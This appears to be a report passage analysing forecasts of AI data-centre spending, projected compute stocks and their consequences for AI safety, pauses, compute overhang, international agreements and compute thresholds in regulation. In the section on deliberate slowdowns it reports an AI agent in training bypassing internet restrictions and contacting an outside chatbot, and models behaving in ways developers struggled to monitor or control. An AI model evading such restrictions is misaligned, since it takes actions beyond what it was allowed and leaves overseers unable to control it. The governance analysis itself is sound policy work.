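In Apollo's consensus, spending doubles in four years, or grows 1.19-fold a year. With price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, new compute then grows about 1.7-fold a year. On UBS's path, spending grows 1.4-fold in 2027, so new compute grows about 2-fold that year. It then grows 1.5-fold in 2028. The consensus for the four companies also gives about 2-fold growth in 2027. Epoch AI estimates 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024.

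Companies can buy more compute even when their spending falls. If spending falls 10 percent in 2028, as Capital Economics expects, they would still buy 1.26 times as much new compute as the year before. Spending would have to fall by about 29 percent in a year for purchases of new compute to shrink.

The next table compares seven paths. It assumes that the world's stock was about 53 million H100e at the end of 2026, of which buyers added 33 million during the year, and that no chips wear out. Several forecasts end too early for the calculation, so the table extends them as follows:

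- UBS: spending stays at $1.5 trillion after 2028.
- JPMorgan: spending grows 1.9-fold in 2027 and then stays flat. This fits the bank's estimate of $7 trillion for 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year.
- Capital Economics: spending follows UBS until 2027, falls 10 percent in 2028 and then stays flat.
- Bust: the same, except that spending halves in 2028.

The first two rows are overshoots. In one, spending grows fast enough to keep new compute growing at the recent pace, and in the other, it grows 50 percent every year, the rate Goldman expects for 2027 alone.

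| Path | New compute in 2027 (2026 = 1) | New compute in 2028 | Years until new compute is 10× the 2026 level | Stock, end of 2028 (million H100e) | Stock, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace continues | 2.5 | 6.3 | 2.5 | 342 | 2,150 |
| Spending grows 50% a year | 2.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 268 | 1,215 |
| Apollo's consensus | 1.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 199 | 605 |
| JPMorgan | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 264 | 677 |
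| UBS | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 215 | 541 |
| Capital Economics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 199 | 473 |
| Bust | 2.0 | 1.4 | 7.9 | 163 | 315 |

Under the projection of $1 trillion a year for five companies, the time required is also 6.2 years. A modest fall in spending in 2028 therefore gives nearly the same result as a plateau from 2027.

The four published forecasts in the table imply similar stocks of compute at the end of 2030, ranging from 473 to 677 million H100e. That 1.4-fold difference equals one year of chip improvement. All four are far below the recent pace, which would require about $4 trillion of spending a year by mid-2029 if spending was $1 trillion in 2026. A forecast that continues the post-2024 growth in compute through 2030 therefore assumes three to five times as much compute as the banks' forecasts imply.

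The forecasts look less discouraging next to the scenarios that assumed the least compute. Dean's *AI 2027* forecast had the world's stock reaching 100 million H100e in December 2027, and every path in the table passes that level. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, a lab could train a model on 100 million H100e once the world had about 385 million, which happens in early 2030 on UBS's path and in mid-2031 in the bust.

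### Checking the conversion

The results depend heavily on price-performance. If more expensive memory limited price-performance growth to 1.2-fold a year, the tenfold increase on Apollo's consensus path would take 6.5 years instead of 4.5. At Epoch AI's measured rate of 1.49-fold, it would take 4.0 years.

JPMorgan's forecast allows a separate check, because the bank also expects the industry to add 151 GW of data center capacity from 2027 to 2031. Its spending forecast works out to about $46 billion per gigawatt, somewhat more than Epoch AI's $38 billion. OpenAI added roughly one million H100e per gigawatt in 2025. If the work chips do per watt grows by a factor of 1.4 each year, a gigawatt added in 2027 would hold about 2 million H100e and one added in 2031 about 7.5 million. If the 151 GW were added evenly over the five years, it would hold about 650 million H100e.

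The dollar spending in the same forecast would buy about 960 million H100e over those years. Some of the difference may come from companies replacing old chips in existing buildings. Even so, the difference suggests that the stocks in the table are too high for the later years, and that a power shortage could slow compute growth even if spending followed the forecast.

### Why the effect would come late

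Companies order chips and start buildings long before they use them. Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). That is more than five times its 2026 capex, although it may include things other than data centers. JPMorgan notes that much of the money the industry raises in 2027 is for projects in 2028, because most data centers take several years to build.

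Suppose a cloud company cuts its chip orders in January 2028, but the chips it has already ordered keep arriving for a year. New chips take one or two quarters to start running, and a frontier training run takes about two months. The first model trained with fewer chips than planned would then be ready between June and September 2029. Until then, outsiders would see models trained on hardware ordered before the cut.

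Chips already installed delay the effect further. In the bust, companies buy 53 percent less new compute in 2028 than on UBS's path, but the world's stock of compute at the end of that year is only 24 percent smaller. The gap grows to 42 percent by the end of 2030. The bust puts the world six months behind UBS's path at the end of 2028 and about 15 months behind at the end of 2030. If task length grows almost in proportion to compute, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, AI systems would handle tasks about a fifth shorter at the end of 2028 and almost two-fifths shorter at the end of 2030.

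These figures make the bust look milder than it would be because they ignore chips that stop being worth running. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* puts the useful life of an AI chip at two to five years. If owners retired every chip after four years, all those sold by the end of 2026 would be gone by the end of 2030. That would remove 10 percent of the stock on UBS's path and 17 percent in the bust. But owners would probably keep old chips longer in a bust, since they would have bought fewer new ones.

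Spending above projections would also take time to affect capability. In the third quarter, Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than it had forecast because suppliers delivered some capacity late, according to CNA. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to data centers, counted about $200 billion of projects that local opponents blocked or delayed in the first half of 2026. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, that is about 5 GW. If companies raised their budgets much faster than suppliers and utilities could build, some of the extra money would go to higher prices, and some of the chips would sit in storage until they had power.

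### Why the effect would be uneven

Specialized cloud companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, now pay much more to borrow and may have to reduce their spending plans, according to Ma's article. But UBS attributes only about 8 percent of AI capex to them. If they halved their spending, the total would fall by 4 percent, which chip improvement would make up for in about six weeks. Halving spending at the five largest companies would reduce the total by 40 percent.

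The leading AI labs could also avoid much of a slowdown by using a larger share of the world's chips. Labs with 20 percent of the stock on UBS's path would need 34 percent in the bust to have the same compute at the end of 2030. Cloud companies with idle chips would lower their prices, which might make this easier. It would be harder if the slump began with the labs, since a lab that was losing customers or investors could not rent more chips even at lower prices.

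Companies can also choose which uses of their chips to prioritize. Meta wrote that its existing and scheduled capacity lets it move resources between model training, its core business and new products. A company short of chips could keep training on schedule and make customers wait, and Microsoft already has more demand than it can serve. If the company prioritized customers instead, its next models would be affected first, even with the same total compute.

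Forecasts of training runs are therefore less sensitive to spending than forecasts of how many copies of a model the world can run. In 2028 and 2029, a spending bust might have little effect on the best model available but greatly reduce the number of people and companies that could use it. By 2031 it would probably affect both.

### Signs to watch

In early 2027, the four companies' quarterly capex will start to indicate which path spending is following. To reach the consensus of $1.04 trillion, their spending has to rise only about 7 percent a quarter from the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 percent a quarter over the past year. That would put it at about $250 billion in the second quarter of 2027. If spending grew fast enough to keep new compute growing 2.5-fold a year, it would be about $310 billion that quarter. A figure near $200 billion would mean the plateau had arrived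 a year earlier than JPMorgan expects.

A single quarter's spending can mislead. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast, but a company executive attributed the shortfall to late deliveries rather than a change of plan, and Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter, according to ANI's *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% To USD 92.3 Bn* (2026). Its forecast for the calendar year did fall, from $175 billion to about $170 billion.

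Commitments and guidance give earlier warning than capex. A fall in Alphabet's commitments, for example, would probably appear well before its capex fell. Meta has not finished its budget for 2027 but expects to keep investing aggressively, while Oracle expects its capex to peak this fiscal year and next. Spending on buildings is another early sign, because chips bought in 2028 will need buildings to house them. Based on the shares of capex that Microsoft reported, its spending on long-lived assets, such as buildings, fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion in a year. Microsoft also rents space from other companies, so the fall does not prove that it plans to buy fewer chips.

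UBS lists three signs of weakening demand that could mean investment is about to fall: slower revenue growth at the AI labs, weaker use of cloud capacity, and falling AI prices that don't attract enough extra use. None of these was visible in the cloud companies' third-quarter results. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103 percent, Azure's 48 percent and Oracle's cloud revenue 62 percent, all faster than in the previous quarter. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that customers had signed contracts for $677 billion of future revenue, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. That would be hard to achieve without much more capacity, so the forecast implies high spending.

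Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip sales will eventually show whether the spending bought compute. If new compute about doubles each year through 2027, that would match the UBS forecast and the four-company consensus. If sales grow much more slowly while capex stays on forecast, the likely causes would be higher prices or a shift of spending toward buildings and power.

The reason for a spending cut would matter as much as its size. UBS would also reconsider its forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the compute that AI needs, or if ever larger investments failed to produce correspondingly better models. Either would lower spending. In the first case, AI progress could continue at its old pace on fewer chips, so a forecaster who simply entered the lower spending into a forecasting model would predict too long a delay. In the second, compute would be less useful than assumed, so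 the forecaster would predict too short a delay.

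## What a spending shortfall or overshoot would change for AI safety and governance

A change in companies' AI budgets, whatever the cause, would affect how much time safety researchers and lawmakers have. Under UBS's forecast, in which spending levels off in 2028, the world's stock of compute reaches 541 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2030. It would reach that size in the summer of 2032 if spending halved in 2028 instead, or in mid-2029 if purchases of compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

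Suppose, for illustration, that AI able to cause a catastrophe becomes possible at that amount of compute. The table shows how much safety work researchers would have to do each year to complete the same total by then.

| Spending path | Date | Years from the end of 2026 | Safety work needed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves in 2028 | Summer 2032 | 5.6 | 71% |
| UBS's forecast | End of 2030 | 4 | 100% |
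| New compute grows 2.5× a year | Mid-2029 | 2.5 | 160% |

A shortfall gives researchers more time, but the extra time helps only if yearly safety work falls by less than 29 percent.

### Less money for safety

Labs publish little about their safety budgets, so outsiders cannot tell how deeply a spending shortfall would cut them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) offers a way to estimate the effects of a cut. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a lab during the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and the lab spends 50 percent of its compute on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Some of these values come from the AI Futures Project's judgments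 and others are Gan's assumptions, so the results are illustrative.

He assumes that half of what safety researchers learn requires no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the lab's compute. A lab would then have to cut that share from 5 percent to 0.9 percent before learning slowed by 29 percent. On these numbers, a shortfall would probably still leave safety researchers ahead, unless labs also dismissed many of them.

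Commercial pressure is a more serious problem. Gan looks for the cheapest way to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 5 percent without delaying any level of capability by more than a year. In that plan, the lab uses all its compute for safety research for the first 7.5 months. Customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of its services over five years, but 52 percent over two years. A lab that needs customers' money to pay for next year's chips could not accept that early loss, though one with patient investors might.

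The same pressure also slows capabilities research, because a lab short of cash moves chips from research to paying customers. By Gan's equations, cutting the research share from 50 to 25 percent would lengthen the takeoff from 18 to about 22 months. A commenter on the forum discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that AI researchers who lose their jobs might move into safety work, though someone would have to pay them when money was short.

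### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues calculated that a compute slowdown would cause delays of several years, assuming AI does not speed up its own development without more chips. Gan's model allows for such a speedup. For the same compute, the best AI at the end of the model's takeoff period makes research ten times as fast as the AI at the start does. If the lab's compute stopped growing when the period began, the period would last about 32 months instead of 18. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year, it would last about 26 months.

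A shortfall can therefore provide extra time even with software-driven acceleration, but 14 months is short compared with the delays Whitfill and colleagues project. The delay would be shorter still if AI researchers could largely make up for running fewer experiments, as Dean expects in *AI 2027*. A shortfall before AI automates research could postpone the whole acceleration by years, while one that began halfway through it would change little.

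If such acceleration is possible, it is wrong to argue that lawmakers can safely wait because a slump has pushed dangerous AI far into the future, or that a slump would leave the world with too little compute to build it. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht thinks the compute needed for AGI is arguably already on order, and expects the leading developers to survive a crash better than most AI companies.

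### Cheap chips after a crash

A crash could also make chips affordable for more developers. At the 2025 rental price of about $1.80 per H100e-hour and 30 percent utilization, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $170 million. If failed companies' chips cut the rental price by three-quarters, the run would cost about $42 million, a saving that would take four years of normal chip improvement. Owners could still keep the chips running at that price, because electricity accounts for less than 5 percent of the 2025 rent.

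Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests instead that companies with enough money to survive the crash could buy compute at "cents on the dollar" and speed up their own research. In that case, cheap chips would strengthen a few rich developers rather than create many new ones. The outcome probably depends on which companies fail. A bankrupt cloud company would sell its chips in bulk to large buyers, whereas one that survived but lost its biggest customer would rent to almost anyone.

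The opportunity would not last long. Fiber-optic companies that failed after 2000 left behind ducts that last for decades, but Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centers may be useful for only three to five years. He also thinks that training sites built far from cities would serve customers too slowly. A reader replied that a signal crosses the United States and returns in under 100 milliseconds, while ChatGPT takes about half a second to begin an answer. The reader is probably right for most uses, so idle training sites could still serve customers.

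### Whether a crash would discredit warnings

Leicht worries more about politics than about the technology. He points out that many AI investments cannot all succeed, because some depend on a few countries running AI for the whole world and others on every country building its own data centers. Some will therefore fail even if AI progresses quickly, and the losses could frighten other investors and make politicians less willing to support the industry.

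If spending fell short, people who have warned about AI would lose credibility, because they earned it by predicting faster progress than others expected, often citing investment figures as evidence. Leicht expects policymakers to remember those claims. He thinks rules against catastrophic risks would suffer especially, since support for them depends on believing that AI will become extremely capable. Populist measures against AI would become more attractive. He advises anyone who had tied their reputation to rising investment to say little until the debate recovers.

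Others see a crash as an opportunity. The forum post *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that labs short of money would struggle to resist restrictions and that the press would turn on them. It adds that safety advocates are badly placed to take advantage of a crash because many of them chose to advise labs and governments from the inside. One reply in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* proposes using the lull in industry lobbying to secure controls on large models and international treaties.

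Both predictions could come true. An angry public might well demand new laws, but those laws could focus more on jobs, electricity prices or wasted money than on loss of control over AI. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites a proposed ban on AI data centers as an example of a poorly designed response.

Leicht wrote soon after GPT-5's disappointing reception in 2025. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have reported incidents in which models behaved in ways their developers struggled to monitor or control. Warnings based on those incidents don't depend on share prices, so a crash should discredit them less than warnings based on spending curves.

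### Slowdowns forced by money and slowdowns by choice

In 2026, labs slowed some of their work for safety reasons while their investment continued to rise. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

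OpenAI then announced a broader halt after an agent in training bypassed internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on September 20. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

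These pauses did not affect chip purchases, whereas a financial slump would cut them while labs kept training on the chips they had. A slump would also affect companies according to their finances rather than the danger of their models, so a careful lab with weak revenue might slow down while a reckless one with rich owners did not.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government in July to prepare ways to "pace" automated AI research. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four:

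- a temporary pause, with companies using all their compute to serve customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results companies must publish
- a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
- a limit on each company's risk, such as a 1 percent chance per month of an existential catastrophe, as judged by outside assessors

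The paper prefers the assessors' limit as a long-term option because a company could still advance when it had good evidence of safety. The example limit is less strict than it looks, since three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach a combined risk of 42 percent in 18 months. If the limit itself stretched development to 30 months, the combined risk would be 60 percent.

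Any of these measures would be more effective if several labs adopted it. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic has proposed that leading labs coordinate a slowdown and argued that one lab pausing alone would achieve much less. The AI Futures Project estimates that if all American companies halted, China would need about a year to catch up.

### Whether unused compute is an overhang

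A pause may also lead to a jump in capabilities later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang by how far leading labs could quickly increase their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and rules allowed it, mainly by training on more compute. A limit on training leads to rapid progress later only if either the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress then largely catches up to where it would have been.

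A financial slump rarely leaves companies with a stockpile of unused chips or lets them scale up quickly afterward. They buy fewer chips during the slump, and when money returns they need a year or more to build data centers. A deliberate pause in AI development can end in a day, with all the new chips already in place. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year. At that rate, a two-week pause would end with about 5 percent more compute than it began with, a six-month pause with twice as much, and a one-year pause with four times as much.

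The table applies Gan's equations to a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period. After the pause, compute grows fourfold per year in every row.

| Growth in the lab's compute during the pause | Takeoff period after the pause | Net delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 12 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 8 months |
| 4× | 11 months | 5 months |

A pause delays the final stage by its full length only if the lab's compute also stops growing. If the lab keeps buying compute, more than half of that delay is lost, and society has less time to react once development resumes. The forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that this rebound is a second-order effect and that nobody should assume it outweighs the time gained. Every row of the table shows a net delay, which supports the post's argument as far as total time is concerned.

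It is harder to say whether the rebound is dangerous. Gan separates the risk of having a dangerous model in use, which grows with time, from the risk of training a stronger one, which depends on the size of the step. Under these assumptions, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if safety research accomplishes nothing, because the lab later spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability. The result would change if taking the same step faster made it more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang believe.

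Chips that serve customers during a pause still count as a compute overhang, because a lab could quickly switch them back to research. The AI Futures Project compares such compute to "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapses. Its scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, therefore includes a way to destroy new chips. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes two versions. Each country could hold kill switches for its rival's data centers, or the two countries could build their data centers in third countries, with American sites in Mongolia and Chinese sites in Canada.

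Compute growth also makes a pause harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because it gets most of its progress by copying the leader. After two years of compute growth, it would need less than six. The leader then has too little time to respond, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months.

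Spending affects how long an agreement would last. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. With his other values unchanged, an agreement would last about three and a half years if compute doubled once a year, and about one year if it doubled every four months. *AI 2040* requires a five-year pause. Cheaper monitoring and shared safety research would help, but in Gan's examples a spending shortfall would help more than either. *AI breakout time*, a proposal from September 2026, suggests modeling a pause on the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Such an agreement would have to limit compute as well as training, or the one-year margin would gradually shrink.

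### When spending runs ahead of forecasts

If new compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, safety researchers would have to work 60 percent faster to get as much done before the AI in the opening example arrived. Labs with growing budgets could achieve some of that speedup by hiring larger safety teams. But passing laws, deciding court cases and training inspectors take about as long whether AI spending is rising or falling.

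A spending overshoot would spread power over AI if many companies were earning money from it. It would concentrate power if one lab's success paid for the spending, since few companies can pay for a trillion-dollar cluster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes that higher spending would spread AI development across more companies. In its high-spending scenario, AI is so profitable that developers release 56 models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. In its low-spending scenario, only one or two developers keep paying for the largest clusters, and there are three such models.

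IFP is most concerned about power concentrating inside a company. If a lab uses its best models to speed up its own research and releases weaker ones, it could gain a large advantage over everyone else in areas such as hacking and persuasion. More compute would widen that gap. International restraint could also concentrate power. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* notes that AI's dependence on a small supply chain gives governments leverage over it, but warns that many versions of an international slowdown would centralize AI development. The *AI 2040* plan tries to avoid this by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

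Very large projects are easier for governments to find. Supporters of the *AI 2040* plan claim that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in data centers large enough for countries to declare, and that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of new ones. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that is $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt, which is cheap if the equipment works. Monitoring would be harder after a crash, as bankrupt companies' chips went to new owners and some ended up at small sites.

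*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would rely on this visibility. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research but preserve today's applications. An overshoot would strengthen governments' military reasons for joining, the same reasons that led Aschenbrenner to expect a government project. It would also make governments more reluctant to slow AI development, because a limit on training could cause a recession if AI investment supplied much of a country's economic growth.

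### The compute threshold

Many laws on advanced AI depend on an estimate of training compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risks", and several American rules use 10^26. Regulators like these thresholds because a company can estimate the compute before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. To get these figures it projected the size of the largest run from spending, then assumed that the other models would be spread below it much as they had been since 2010.

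| | Low spending | Median | High spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10^28 FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

The low scenario has so few models mainly because Epoch AI also assumed fewer releases and fewer developers near the frontier, not because it assumed lower spending. Epoch AI found that its projections were more sensitive to the total number of models than to investment. By 2030, a training run of 10^26 FLOP will be ordinary. If the largest run in the median scenario uses 10^29 FLOP, a run on a $30 billion cluster would use about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 150 times the 10^26 threshold.

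A spending slump could even increase the number of models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, because it could make chips cheaper, an effect Epoch AI did not model. After a crash, the price of a training run that size could fall to tens of millions of dollars, and universities, startups and companies outside the technology industry would begin training these models. Regulators would then oversee many small developers with no compliance staff, while the leading labs trained fewer models.

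The projection also leaves out some models that a law might cover. Epoch AI counts only notable models with a published or estimated amount of compute, and it counts models built on the same training run as one, such as DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Labs short of chips would have good reason to build on old models instead of training new ones from scratch, and a rule that counted only new training runs would miss those improvements.

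Regulators could raise the threshold on a fixed schedule as the frontier advances, but the schedule would depend on a spending forecast. Suppose a law set the threshold at a tenth of the largest run and raised it 4.6-fold a year, the growth in Epoch AI's median scenario. If the largest run then grew only 1.4-fold a year because spending had stalled, the threshold would pass the largest run in less than two years, and the law would then cover no new models. Defining the threshold as a fraction of the largest recent run avoids this. At one-tenth, the law would cover between 3 and 56 of the models released in 2030, depending on the scenario.

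A compute threshold that rises with the largest training runs has a drawback, because danger depends on what a model can do, not on its rank. Epoch AI cites estimates that algorithms improve between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would be as useful as a run of between 2 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP with 2025 methods. A rising threshold would therefore exempt models more capable than the ones that first worried lawmakers, while a fixed one would cover hundreds of models. The best compromise is probably a low fixed threshold for simple reporting and a higher, relative one for expensive duties such as outside testing. Regulators would also need to test models below both thresholds, since neither measures capability directly.

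### Preparing for early and late dates

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Uncertainty about spending makes this worse by adding years to the range of dates when a given AI capability might arrive. Estimates by AI Futures Project members of when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. The members agree that governments should slow development sharply at that point, but disagree about whether to begin now.

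Which arrival date to prepare for depends on how much the preparation would reduce risk, as well as on how likely the date is. Suppose a strategist gives dangerous AI a 30 percent chance of arriving before 2030 and a 70 percent chance of arriving later. A year of work on emergency measures would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points if AI came early, and a year of work on long-term institutions would reduce it by 1 point if AI came late. The expected reduction is slightly larger for the institutions, at 0.7 points compared with 0.6.

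But the strategist can do one job now and the other after 2030. If postponing the institutions reduces their value by a fifth, starting with emergency measures yields 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 1.16 points. Starting with institutions yields only 0.7, because emergency measures come too late to help in the early case. Even if a spending slump halved the chance of early AI to 15 percent, the strategist should still start with emergency measures. If postponing the institutions reduced their value by nine-tenths, however, the strategist should start with them instead.

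This is a reason to start now on anything that takes a long time to prepare, such as verification equipment and trained auditors, whatever one expects companies to spend. Short-lived restrictions can wait until the danger is closer. felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pausing before the critical period may gain no time later, and prefers measures that governments can adjust, such as a tax or a cap on compute that rises at a variable rate. An adjustable cap also works better in a slump, since regulators could tighten or loosen it once they saw how much compute companies had.

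IFP looks for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research turns out to be less dangerous than feared. Several of its 23 recommendations would also hold up on any spending path:

- Records of who owns American AI chips would reveal very large projects in a boom and show where a bankrupt company's chips went in a slump.
- A demonstration data center that outsiders can fully verify would take years to build, and negotiators would need the technology before they could agree to a long pause.
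- Better defenses against cyberattacks and biological weapons would protect people from existing AI models, which a crash would not remove.
- A well-funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, could assess models of any size. IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year.

The AI Futures Project proposes a trial in which labs spend 5 to 20 percent of their compute on published safety research. Labs could afford this in a boom but would find it hard to keep up in a slump, so a government that wants the research to continue would have to make a minimum share binding while labs still have money.

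The value of IFP's proposals to expand electricity supply and make data centers easier to build depends much more on how AI spending changes. The proposals would help the United States keep its lead if investment kept growing, but after a crash, utilities might own power plants built for data centers that nobody finished.
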